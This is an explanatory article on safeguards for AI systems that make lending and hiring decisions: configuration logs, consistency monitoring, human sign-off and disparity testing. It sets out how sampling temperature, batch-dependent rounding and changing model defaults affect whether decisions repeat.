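# Safeguards for deployed AI decision systems: configuration logs, drift monitoring, human approval and disparity testing

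## The four safeguards and how a language model produces a decision

An AI decision system is software that uses a model to make or recommend a decision about a person. Employers use such systems to shortlist job applicants, insurers to approve claims, lenders to grant credit and hospitals to rank patients by urgency. For decades, most of them worked like scorecards, using a formula to add up points for income, debts or test results. Many newer ones use a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, so they can process a whole file of forms, letters and notes. Unlike a scorecard, which gives the same person the same score every time, a language model may approve an application one day and refuse it the next, even though nothing in the file has changed.

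A small bank, for example, might screen loan applications this way. Each file would hold the applicant's income, debts and payment record, plus a short letter, and the prompt (the bank's standing instruction to the model) would ask for a yes or a no. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, uses a similar setup in its lending task, which gives the model the role of an underwriting assistant and the instruction "Decide whether to APPROVE this loan application". If the files were job applications instead, a "yes" would mean an interview.

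The bank could apply four safeguards to its model. A configuration log records each decision and what produced it. Consistency monitoring reruns a fixed collection of files, the audit set, on a schedule and after every change, and compares the new answers with the old. Human sign-off holds back a high-stakes decision until a named person with authority to refuse it has approved it. Disparity testing measures whether demographic groups fare differently and whether added detail in the files widens any gap.

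The configuration is everything besides the case that shapes the output: the model version, the prompt, the tools the model can call, the serving software that runs it, the effort setting (how much a reasoning model works through before it answers) and the sampling parameters, which control the last step, turning the model's calculations into a word on the screen. People who hope to find a safe setting mostly look for it in that last step.

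### From scores to an answer

Software first cuts the prompt and the file into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model converts this sequence into a list of numbers, h, that represents the text so far. It then compares h with a stored list of numbers, w_i, for each token i in its vocabulary, which typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on randomness in AI agents, write the comparison as z_i = w_i · h + b_i, where b_i is a fixed adjustment for that token. The result, z_i, is a raw score that can be negative, and the scores need not add up to any fixed total. Nothing is random up to this point, since the same text, model and numerical conditions give the same scores.

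A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum over all tokens j makes the values add up to one. A small temperature T stretches the differences between scores before the exponential is applied, and a large T shrinks them.

Suppose that for one applicant only "yes" and "no" have any real chance, and that "yes" scores 0.5 higher. The formula then reduces to 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5/T)) for the probability of "yes". At T = 1 this is 1 / 1.61, or 0.62. At T = 0.5 the lead divided by T is 1, and the probability rises to 0.73. At T = 0.2 it is 2.5, and the probability rises to 0.92.

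The decoder, the software that picks the token, then draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. At T = 1, a number up to 0.62 produces "yes" and a higher one produces "no", so a draw of 0.70 means the loan is refused. At T = 0.5, the cutoff for "yes" rises to 0.73, so the same draw means the loan is granted.

If p is the probability of a "yes", two runs of this file produce different answers with probability 2p(1−p), because the "yes" can come from either run.

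| Temperature | Probability of "yes" | Probability of "no" | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 does surprisingly little to make repeated answers agree. The formula is undefined at T = 0 because it would require dividing by zero, so software treats that value as an instruction to choose the highest-scoring token every time, a method known as greedy decoding. Identical requests should then get identical answers, but in practice the answers can still differ because the underlying probabilities shift slightly from run to run. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured these shifts in *Beyond Reproducibility* and found them mostly in probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9.

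Two other sampling parameters cut the list of candidates before the draw. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a set threshold. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one. Both settings interact with temperature. With a top-p threshold of 0.9 and T = 1, both answers remain possible for the bank's applicant, since "yes" alone reaches only 0.62. At the same threshold, lowering T to 0.2 brings "yes" above 0.9 on its own, which eliminates the 8% chance of refusal shown in the table. A bank that had recorded only "top-p 0.9" could not later tell whether this applicant had faced a 38% chance of refusal or none. The bank may not control these settings, since some model makers have withdrawn temperature and some models accept a value but ignore it, as *Wrong and More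 Confident* (2026) reports of GPT-5.5.

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, had an open model from Google decide synthetic mortgage applications by choosing between two tokens. They blocked every token except the letters A, for approval, and B, for denial. The letter with the higher score was the decision, and they used the difference between the two scores to measure confidence.

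A reasoning model writes a long chain of tokens before its final answer, and the decoder may draw every one of them. An early difference changes the text from which the model computes all later scores. *Thought Branches* (2025) generated 500 chains for each combination of résumé and applicant name with a small reasoning model, chosen because its yes-or-no interview decisions varied so much. For a reasoning model, 2p(1−p) still holds if p is the share of complete runs that end in "yes", but the temperature formula no longer gives p directly.

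### Noise and bias

A refusal that depends on the random draw and a refusal that occurs every time are different kinds of error. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's 2021 book on human judgment, explains the difference with teams at a shooting range. Bias is when a team's shots cluster to one side of the bull's-eye, and noise is when they scatter all around it. A team can have both.

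Their most useful observation for the bank concerns the back of the target. Someone who sees only the holes, without the bull's-eye, cannot say which team aims best but can see at once which team scatters. The bank can likewise measure noise by running its files twice, with no idea who would have repaid. To measure bias it needs something from outside, such as repayment records or a comparison between groups. ("Bias" here is the statistical term for error in one direction. As *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a law-review notice of the book, points out, the three do not use it as a synonym for discrimination. A model that refuses too many applicants of every kind is biased in their sense.)

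The book presents machines as a cure for noise. In the McKinsey Quarterly interview *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony promised that with algorithms there would be "no mood, no temperature, no difference between your judgments and my judgments". By temperature he meant the weather, as Kahneman had just mentioned that judges' sentences vary with the heat. Sibony is right about scorecards, but language models have a sampling setting that is also called temperature, and sampling at a temperature above zero reintroduces noise because the same input can produce different outputs. The law-review notice made a related complaint, that the book classes machine learning with fixed rules and so treats it as noiseless.

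The usual measure of noise in an AI decision system is the flip rate, the share of cases whose decision changes when someone runs the same case again, or runs it with one stated change. Published figures are hard to compare because researchers count flips differently. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare pairs of answers on 29 tasks, 50 times each at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of runs departed from the majority verdict. By that count, the bank's applicant has a flip rate of 38% at T = 1, where the chance that two runs disagree is 47%. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) counts the repeats that differ from the first run, which would give the applicant an average flip rate of 47%. For plain yes-or-no answers, 13.6% off the majority would mean that two runs disagree between 13.6% and 23.5% of the time, depending on how unevenly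 the flips are spread across tasks. Yagubyan's were spread very unevenly, with roughly three tasks in ten never flipping and 28% having flip rates above 20%.

Noise mostly affects close cases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) ran a commercial grading model five times on the same material. About 3% of the verdicts on one set of answers changed at least once, and every change was in a case whose average probability was within 0.1 of an even chance. A strong model may show almost no noise on clear cases. In *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, Han (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 on 32 invented financial cases with no control over sampling, and 959 of 960 runs gave the usual answer for their case. The exception changed a credit approval to a referral. This result is reassuring for most of a bank's files, but less so for applicants close to the approval threshold.

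Voting over repeated runs helps, but again it helps least with close decisions. Yagubyan found that a majority of 11 runs matched the 50-run verdict 95% of the time on average. For the bank's applicant at T = 1, a majority of 11 would still be "no" about one time in five. Voting also converges on the model's most frequent answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

### What changing the temperature does to a wrong answer

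Suppose the half-point lead for "yes" is a mistake and the applicant cannot afford the loan. The model wrongly answers "yes" 62% of the time at T = 1, 92% of the time at T = 0.2, and every time under greedy decoding. If the model instead wrongly favoured "no", greedy decoding would always reject a creditworthy applicant. In either case, the answers on the audit set would be consistent.

Han produced an instance of this with 32 real credit applications, chosen to cover the range of risk. An earlier credit model had denied 12 of them, referred 10 for review and approved 10. A small open model at temperature zero approved all 32 in all five runs, with word-for-word identical output. The earlier model's denials need not all have been correct, but a lender that approves everyone in such a sample is not judging risk. At the default temperature, only about 86% of runs gave the most frequent answer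 for their application, but that answer was still approval for all 32. The randomness gave some applicants worse answers by chance, without making the system any better at telling applicants apart.

This follows from the formula, because dividing all scores by the same positive number never changes their order. Top-k and top-p also never move a lower-ranked token above a higher-ranked one. So for a one-token answer, no sampling parameter can make a less preferred answer more likely than the preferred one. *B-score* (2025) shows how strong a preference can be. When asked for a random digit at temperature 1.5, OpenAI's older GPT-4o still answered 7 about 40% of the time.

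Lowering the temperature can widen a gap between groups or hide it. Suppose two copies of a file differ only in the applicant's name, and "yes" leads by 0.5 under one name and by 0.1 under the other. At T = 1 the approval probabilities are 62% and about 52%, a gap of 10 points. At T = 0.2 they are 92% and 62%, a gap of 30 points. Under greedy decoding both copies are always approved and the gap disappears, though the lead for "yes" is still 0.4 larger under the first name. If "yes" instead trailed by 0.1 under the second name, greedy decoding would always approve the first copy and never the second.

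So there is little reason to expect a "fair" temperature, and experiments have not found one. *DIF* (2025), a benchmark of implicit bias, found that varying the temperature made bias scores noisier, with no clear pattern across models. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested four older models on programming tasks and found that no single temperature minimised bias in all of them. A high temperature also makes gaps between groups harder to measure. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) observed with résumé scores that it adds variation between runs, which can be mistaken for a difference between groups.

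### Relevant and irrelevant context

The two names in that example also raise the question of which details in the file should affect the decision. Contextual sensitivity is the degree to which a decision responds to surrounding detail. A teacher who allows for a pupil's illness when marking an essay shows it, and so does one who gives higher marks for neat handwriting. In the bank's case, it is a merit if the answer changes because the letter explains that two late payments fell during a hospital stay, but a fault if it changes because the letter is chatty.

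Low temperature does not suppress the fault. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) tested eight models at temperature zero on dilemmas, each presented in five versions with the same underlying structure. Repeats of the same version agreed 91.7 to 98.6% of the time, but in 31 to 43% of the sets, the choice changed between versions. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), adding conversational particles to a text changed about 12% of a Llama model's decisions under greedy decoding, compared with roughly 2% for a GPT model. The fault therefore varies a great deal between models, and a bank can reduce it by choosing a less susceptible one.

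Too little sensitivity is also a problem. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring models, found that yes-or-no decisions often did not change when an applicant's relevant qualifications did. This can happen with greedy decoding: the answer stays "yes" if a new qualification raises the lead of "yes" from 0.5 to 1.5, and stays "no" if it only narrows the gap by which "yes" trails from 1.5 to 0.5.

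### Why the safeguards should not depend on the settings

At low temperature, the model consistently makes its most likely errors. Raising the temperature makes the bank's decisions about applicants increasingly random, but the same underlying errors remain. Unlike temperature, the prompt, the model and the effort setting affect the scores themselves, and changing one of them may well remove a particular bias. The bank can only find out by testing, though, and the next change can bring the bias back, so the safeguards should apply to every configuration.

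The log comes first because the other checks depend on it. Nobody can explain a change in the answers without knowing what produced them before and after. Even careful researchers sometimes omit this information. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* requested the "latest" version of the grading model in its main runs and did not record which version replied.

Monitoring is meant to catch both noise and drift, a change over time in a system's behaviour or accuracy that comes from the model, its serving software or the cases it receives. A satnav drifts as its maps age, even if its owner changes nothing. Drift can also occur in a system with no randomness. Han refitted a simple, fully repeatable credit formula on more data without changing its code or cut-offs. Overall accuracy barely moved, but 23 of 1,937 decisions changed. One applicant's risk score fell from 0.5580 to 0.5488, crossing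 a cut-off at 0.55, and a denial became a referral. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, calls for fresh tests after model updates, new data, prompt edits or changes in the user population.

Disparity testing looks for a steady preference for one group, which rerunning a decision will not reveal. A disparity is a difference between groups in the rate or quality of decisions. If a landlord offers viewings to eight in ten callers with one kind of surname and six in ten with another, the disparity is 20 percentage points. Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage test found almost no disparity, with approval rates of 27.27% under typically White names and 27.13% under typically Black ones. Yet the name changed the outcome in 22 of 1,500 pairs, 12 in one direction and 10 in the other. These changes nearly cancelled out in the averages, which can therefore hide effects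 on individual applicants.

Human sign-off is the remaining safeguard for an applicant whom the model wrongly refuses on every run. It means that a decision takes effect only after someone with the power to reject it has approved it. A pharmacist does the same when checking a prescription before handing over the medicine. Han separates four levels of authority for AI in finance (assist, recommend, act with approval, act autonomously), and sign-off amounts to keeping high-stakes decisions at the "act with approval" level. The reviewer needs the file as well as the model's stated reasons. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) ran 100 approve-or-remove cases 1,000 times each at temperature 0.1. No decision flipped, but in half the cases the reasoning was unstable from run to run, so a reviewer who reads one explanation may be reading one of several.

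## Identical requests at temperature zero

At temperature zero, the bank should get the same answer whenever it submits the same file. The best-known test of this is in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, published in September 2025. The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, 1,000 times at temperature zero, and let each answer run to 1,000 tokens. It got 80 different answers. The most common one came up 78 times, so two runs picked at random would have matched word for word less than 8% of the time.

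Every answer began with the same 102 tokens. Then, after "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in", 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". This difference is harmless because Queens is part of New York City, but one changed word can change everything that follows. The 992 must also have diverged later, because no single version appeared more than 78 times. When the company replaced some of the software that served the model and reran the test with the same model, prompt and temperature, all 1,000 answers were identical.

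If the bank asks for only "yes" or "no", two answers to the same request can differ at only one token. If it uses a reasoning model that writes several thousand tokens before deciding, two runs can diverge at any of those tokens.

### How other people's requests change an answer

Computers store most numbers with a limited count of digits and round off the rest. BF16, a 16-bit format in which many language models run, has no number between 1 and about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1, whose exact sum is 1.0043 in any order. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just over half the gap, so adding 1 rounds the total up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives a result that rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that also rounds down to 1.

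A model's raw score for a token comes from a long chain of such sums, and the order of addition depends on how the software divides the work. GPUs, the chips that run language models, have many cores that calculate in parallel. To keep them busy, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. With a large batch, each core can add whole sums from beginning to end. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum into pieces, give the pieces to different cores and add up the subtotals. Splitting a sum changes how the numbers are grouped, and therefore how the results are rounded.

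The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. Another user's request can therefore change the last digits of the score for "yes" on a loan application, although no information passes between the two requests. Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by rewriting the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This property is called batch invariance.

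Before that, engineers usually blamed a race between the cores. If a program adds each core's result to a running total as it arrives, the order of addition depends on which core finishes first, and that can vary from run to run. Some programs work this way, but the part of a language model that generates text normally doesn't. The company multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on one GPU, with parallel cores and rounding, and the result was the same to the last bit every time. The server would likewise give the same set of answers to the same set of requests, but the bank controls only one request in the set.

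This account is probably right about most servers, but output can vary even when a prompt runs alone. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran one prompt four times on an Nvidia H100 chip, with greedy decoding and nothing else in the batch, and got two different texts. The variation stopped when they switched off one of Nvidia's standard routines. In one comparison, the texts diverged at step 280, where a token's score fell from 24.625 to 24.5 and another token overtook it. That difference of 0.125 is the smallest that BF16 can represent for numbers of that size.

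These differences sometimes change the final answer. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on SGLang, a widely used serving program, and the final answer changed on 33 of 1,319 school maths problems (2.5%). Qi and colleagues looked at 188 queries in which a model had to choose a software function to call, and the other requests in the batch changed the call in two of them. Neither task is a loan decision, so the bank cannot assume these rates apply to its own decisions. They do suggest that the problem is small in any one run but certain to appear in a large enough set of files.

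### Near ties and numerical precision

Under greedy decoding, a tiny change in a score matters only if the top two tokens have nearly equal scores. Yuan and colleagues found an example in a small reasoning model. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, after the same text, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the two answers diverged.

Fu and colleagues explain why middling probabilities are the most affected. They ran each prompt 50 times alongside a changing set of other requests, on four models and four kinds of chip, and found that the raw scores varied by similar amounts whatever the token's probability. The softmax function then reduces the effect of this variation on probabilities near 0 or 1. For the bank's applicant, "yes" leads "no" by 0.5. If rounding raises the lead by 0.1, the probability of "yes" at T = 1 goes from 62% to just under 65%.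 If "yes" had led by 5, the same change would have raised its probability from 99.3% by less than a tenth of a point. Most tokens are similarly stable, with probabilities that hardly moved between runs in roughly 90% of cases and moved by some five points in about 1%.

The effect of server load depends on the temperature. Above zero, the odds for every file with a middling probability differ slightly between a busy server and a quiet one. At zero, only files near 50% are at risk, but for those the answer itself can flip. The copy of the bank's file in which a different name cut the lead for "yes" to 0.1 is close enough to worry about. Fu and colleagues suggest estimating how vulnerable an answer is from the token probabilities in a single run, instead of repeating it dozens of times. This would suit a one-token decision if the bank's supplier reveals the probabilities. It works less well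 for a reasoning model, where the final "yes" may look certain because the near tie came 3,000 tokens earlier.

Computing with more digits reduces the variation between runs. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On a set of competition maths problems, the standard deviation of a DeepSeek reasoning model's accuracy across the 12 set-ups was about nine percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32, a 32-bit format. The nine points sound worse than they are, because the set has only 30 problems and one changed answer moves the score by more than three points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was one point in BF16 and 0.12 in FP32. An ordinary Qwen model of similar size, which writes much shorter answers, varied by under two points on both sets even in BF16.

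FP32 makes flips rare but doesn't rule them out. Storing the model's numbers in FP32 also takes twice as much memory as storing them in 16 bits, so the team's remedy keeps them in 16 bits and uses FP32 only for the calculations.

### A reproducibility test on financial tasks

In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) tested which models a bank could rely on to give the same output when a request is repeated. In 480 runs, they gave five models three tasks at temperatures of 0 and 0.2, with 16 runs for each combination. The tasks were to answer questions from the annual filings of three American banks, turn plain-English requests into database queries, and write short client messages in a fixed format. Outputs counted as consistent only if their text matched character for character.

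| Model | Questions on filings, T = 0 / 0.2 | Database queries, T = 0 / 0.2 | Client messages, T = 0 / 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% / 56.3% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Granite 3 8B | 100% / 87.5% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% / 56.3% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56.3% / 25% | 100% / 100% | 87.5% / 87.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% / 12.5% | 12.5% / 31.3% | 12.5% / 12.5% |

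The two smallest models reproduced every output at temperature zero, while the largest, an open model from OpenAI, reproduced hardly any. The paper's abstract puts the largest model at 12.5% "regardless of configuration", but its results show 31.3% for database queries at T = 0.2. With 16 runs, those figures correspond to two and five consistent outputs. Chance could easily produce that difference, so it need not mean that a little randomness helped.

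Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that large models are inherently less repeatable and that banks should use models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for regulated work. Both work at IBM, which makes Granite. The evidence does not support their claim about large models. The model in the Feynman experiment has 235 billion parameters, almost twice as many as GPT-OSS-120B, and it reproduced all 1,000 answers once the serving software changed. Fu and colleagues compared four sizes of one Google model, from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, and saw no effect of size on the variation in probabilities. The results in the table have other possible explanations. GPT-OSS is a reasoning model, so it writes more tokens per answer and has more chances to diverge. All the models except Qwen also ran on a cloud service whose batches the two researchers did not control. The bank therefore has good reason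 to test its own model on its own server, with its own task, rather than choose one by size.

Identical text is also a stricter standard than an identical decision. A follow-up paper, *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026), compared the decisions of AI agents, which are models that can call tools, such as a sanctions check, before they answer. At temperature zero, Google's older Gemini 2.0 Flash made the same decision in all three runs on 47 of 50 cases about faulty data, but on only 34 of 50 about suspicious transactions. Some of the differences may not be real changes in the model's decision, because the program silently filled in "investigate" when it could not find a valid decision in the model's answer. Even so, temperature zero clearly did not guarantee the same decision every time a case was run.

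The number of repeats matters when reading such figures. If a system gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%, three independent runs will all agree 73% of the time, and eight runs only 43%. A supplier's report of perfect agreement over three runs is therefore weak evidence that its system always gives the same answer.

### What a recorded temperature is good for

Suppose a refused applicant complains a year later and the bank's log records a temperature of 0. An investigator can conclude from this entry that the software was not supposed to draw at random and that "no" was the model's leading answer at the time. She cannot be certain of recreating the refusal, because it depended partly on other customers' traffic during that second, which the bank has no record of. If she reruns the file and gets a "yes", the original may have been a near tie, or something in the system may have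 changed since.

The log entry may also be false. Khatchadourian found that his logs showed the intended temperature of zero for Anthropic's Claude models, but the program had never sent them a temperature, so they had run at their default setting.

For both reasons the bank has to store the full output it actually served. A rerun is only evidence of what the system tends to do. If the system is an agent, the bank also has to store the information it looked up. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) replayed 100 invented financial cases three times each on GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, without sending any sampling parameters. Runs reached the most common decision for their case 94 to 95% of the time, but their full sequence of tool calls, including inputs and results, matched the most common sequence only 45 to 52% of the time. In one case, all three Claude Sonnet 5 runs used the same tools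 in the same order and passed the problem to a human. But the first run had searched the records for a slightly different phrase and found no precedent, while the other two found an entry covering 50 earlier cases. Someone who reran that case and saw the same decision could be looking at evidence the original run never had.

A bank that runs its own model can get much closer to exact replay, even above temperature zero. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a sampled answer is repeatable if the pseudo-random numbers start from the same seed and the model, text, software and arithmetic all match. A seed alone usually isn't enough with a rented service, because it fixes the random draw but the batch can still vary.

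Speed was long the main objection to matching the arithmetic, but it is now a much weaker one. In its 2025 test, Thinking Machines Lab needed 26 seconds for 1,000 short answers from a small model with the normal software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 with an improved one. *LLM-42* (2026) reported in January that a single request needing repeatable output could cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%, and suggested that this might be why hardly anyone used the method outside debugging and verification. By November, Xin and colleagues had cut the time per token to between 1.04 and 1.17 times normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the repeatable modes built into two common serving programs. The method of Qi and colleagues added less than 1% to the response time of ordinary batching and applies only to chosen requests, so the bank could use it for loan decisions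 and not for its chatbot.

All these methods work only while the hardware and software stay the same. After an upgrade, the same request may no longer produce the same answer, so the stored output is still needed.

### Whether decisions should be repeatable at all

The usual argument for repeatable decisions is that like cases should be treated alike. If two people submit identical applications and only one gets the loan because the server was less busy, the bank cannot justify refusing the other. A fixed rule is also easier to contest, since a bank that finds an error in one case can correct it in every case it affected. Khatchadourian and Franco apply this argument to audits, saying that a bank should be able to show a regulator that identical customer profiles lead to identical decisions.

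Repeatability helps less than one might hope, because real applicants almost never have identical files. Even at temperature zero, a chatty letter can get a different answer from a formal one.

Creel and Hellman (2021) raise a deeper objection in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*. They argue that an arbitrary decision is not normally a moral wrong in itself. If one employer rejects applications written in green ink, the applicant can apply elsewhere. But when many employers use the same algorithm, or different ones built on the same data, one arbitrary rule can shut the same person out of a whole field of opportunities, and applying the rule consistently makes this worse.

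Suppose ten lenders use the same model, and for one creditworthy applicant it wrongly gives "no" a logit 0.5 higher than "yes". Under greedy decoding, all ten refuse. If each lender samples independently at T = 1, each has a 38% chance of approving, and the chance that all ten refuse is 0.62 to the tenth power, which is less than 1%.

The same calculation applies to applicants the model is right to refuse. With ten lenders drawing independently, a person who cannot afford the loan is almost certain to get one. Randomness across lenders helps people refused in error only by overriding the model's refusals, whether or not they are correct. For credit this seems a bad trade-off in general, though it might be a good one for applicants about whom the model has very little information.

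A hospital with 20 doses and 50 eligible patients must turn 30 away, however good its predictions are. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that allocations of this kind should often involve chance. They start from the claims people have on the resource. If two patients have nearly equal claims to the last dose, a ranking gives it to the one who scores 0.52 over the one who scores 0.51, although predictions are rarely accurate enough to separate them. A lottery would give both patients a chance, and a weighted lottery could give better odds to the one with the stronger claim. They cite a paper on a weighted lottery for a scarce COVID-19 antibody treatment.

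A lottery sometimes passes over the person who would have benefited most. This is a serious drawback when the scores separate people reliably, but a minor one when the difference between two scores is mostly noise. The case for a lottery is therefore strongest near the cut-off, and where many institutions would otherwise rank the same people in the same order.

None of this justifies the variation in the Feynman experiment. In a proper lottery, somebody chooses the odds beforehand and can defend them, whereas nobody chose or knows the odds that batch effects produce, and those odds shift with the traffic. The effects may also fall unevenly on applicants, since Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches, and people who apply in the evening after work may differ from those who apply at eleven in the morning. Nothing stops a clerk who dislikes an answer from also resubmitting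 the file until they get one they like.

The randomness in sampling at T = 1 is deliberate, but it too makes a poor lottery. The odds come from the model's scores, so a name that raises the score also raises the chance of being drawn.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) makes the most forceful case against repeatable output, but even it separates intentional sampling from accidental variation in the serving system. It mainly objects that a single greedy answer conceals the range of answers a model might give, including rare and dangerous ones. This is a good argument about how the bank should test, because an audit run once at temperature zero cannot distinguish an applicant at 51% from one at 99%. It is a weak argument for deciding real applications by a draw. The paper also proposes a more modest goal than identical output, distributional reproducibility, which means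 that the frequencies of different answers stay the same even if individual answers vary. A lottery needs at least that for its stated odds to be accurate.

An organisation that wants a lottery can keep it outside the model. The model scores the applicants as repeatably as the hardware allows, and the organisation stores the scores. A separate program then draws among applicants too close to the cut-off to tell apart, using odds and a seed that the organisation fixed before anyone saw the names. Hydari and Iqbal include a small non-AI program of this kind, in which two random number generators started from the same seed make the same draws. An applicant who loses can ask to see the list, the odds and the seed, and check the result on a laptop.

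## Logging after model makers withdrew the temperature setting

On many current models, the bank can no longer choose a temperature, so it has none to log. Anthropic says in its guide to moving software onto Claude Opus 5 that Claude Opus 4.7 and later models return an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything other than the default. It advises customers to remove these settings and guide the model through the prompt. It also notes that temperature 0 never guaranteed identical answers.

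According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a request can include a temperature or top-p only when the effort setting is "none", which switches reasoning off. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that setting, so customers can't set a temperature on them. On GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, the bank could use reasoning or set a temperature, but not both. Requests with reasoning also no longer return token probabilities, which Fu and colleagues wanted to use to spot answers close to flipping.

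Answers from these models still vary from run to run, but the bank can no longer control the sampling. A rule requiring the bank to log the temperature would produce a column of blanks or identical values, which could not explain why two applicants got different answers.

### Defaults that change with the model

The effort setting now matters more. Anthropic's *Effort* lists five levels, from low to max, which affect everything the model writes, including its reasoning and tool calls. A request that doesn't set an effort level runs at the model's default.

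Suppose the bank wrote its program for Claude Opus 4.6 without specifying reasoning or effort settings. At each upgrade it changed the model's name. Its only other change was to delete the temperature setting when that began to cause errors.

| Claude model | Custom temperature | Reasoning before the answer, by default | Effort, by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Accepted | Off | High |
| Opus 4.8 | Rejected | Off | High |
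| Opus 5 | Rejected | On | High |
| Opus 5.5 | Rejected | Always on | Medium |

When the bank moved to Opus 5, the model began to reason before answering. The later move to Opus 5.5 lowered the effort by one level. Because the bank sent no settings, a log of the settings it sent would show neither change.

The bank can't tell from the documentation how the second change affected its decisions. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* warns that the new model tends to think more than Opus 5 at the same effort level, which works against the lower default. It advises customers to set the effort explicitly and repeat their tests. Even an explicit "medium" can produce different amounts of thinking on different models, as it does on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Sonnet 5. The bank should therefore also log how many tokens the model wrote, the closest available measure of how much reasoning a decision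 received.

OpenAI's defaults have moved in the other direction. *Upgrading to GPT-5.6 Sol* warns that requests that don't set effort, which commonly ran at "none" on GPT-5.4, run at "medium" on GPT-5.6. The guide tells developers to record the effective effort for each use of a model, including any default. GPT-5.6 can also reuse its reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation unless the customer opts out, whereas older models used only the current turn's reasoning. If a lender's program puts several applicants through one conversation, the model's reasoning about one applicant could now affect how it assesses the next.

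A model can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI offers an alias, "chat-latest", that always points to the newest model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) shows that the company pointed it at a new version on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November, so a log entry with only the alias would not identify the model. OpenAI recommends other models for business software, but those can change too. On 25 September, three days after it released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the company fixed a bug that had made both models worse at reading images, but did not change their names. If a lender had used Luna to read scanned payslips that week, it could tell which files were read before the fix only from the time of each decision in its log.

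### How much hiring scores vary at the default settings

Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, measured how much a model's judgments vary when the customer sets neither temperature nor effort. They used 572 real CVs from 11 occupations, with one job description and 41 to 65 candidates per occupation. GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and two decision models, JEV and Laya, each scored every CV seven times. Decision models are specialised programs that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text.

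All four models answered the same seven questions about each CV, such as what share of the required skills it showed, using scales of four or five levels. The researchers weighted the answers, from 30 points for required skills down to 5 for education, and combined them into a score out of 100. The five highest scores in each pool made the shortlist.

To measure how stable the shortlists were, the team averaged each CV's seven scores and took the best five in each pool as the reference shortlist. They counted how many of those five were missing from each run's top five. They also labelled a CV "fit" if it scored at least 50, and counted the labels that differed from that CV's most common label. The last column of the table comes from a separate set of 1,759 pairs of CVs and job descriptions already marked as suitable or unsuitable.

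| Model | Standard deviation of a CV's score | Labels that differed from the usual one | Reference shortlist missing from a run | Chance of ranking a suitable CV above an unsuitable one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.11 points | 5.6% | 29.6% | 65% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.43 points | 1.7% | 18.3% | 64% |
| JEV | 0.50 points | 0.7% | 2.9% | 63% |
| Laya | 0 | 0% | 0% | 52% |

On average, a run with Luna left out about 1.5 of the five reference candidates, and a run with Sol left out just under one. An employer who runs the model only once should probably expect more disagreement than this, because the reference is an average that includes the run being compared with it. Two single runs would tend to differ more from each other than either does from the reference.

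Ties, by contrast, raise the measured disagreement. The two OpenAI models had to choose one level per question, so many CVs received equal scores. If two candidates tied for fifth place in all seven runs, each would get half a place under this measure, which counts as disagreement even though no score had changed. A tie-break rule would therefore remove some of the 18% and 30%.

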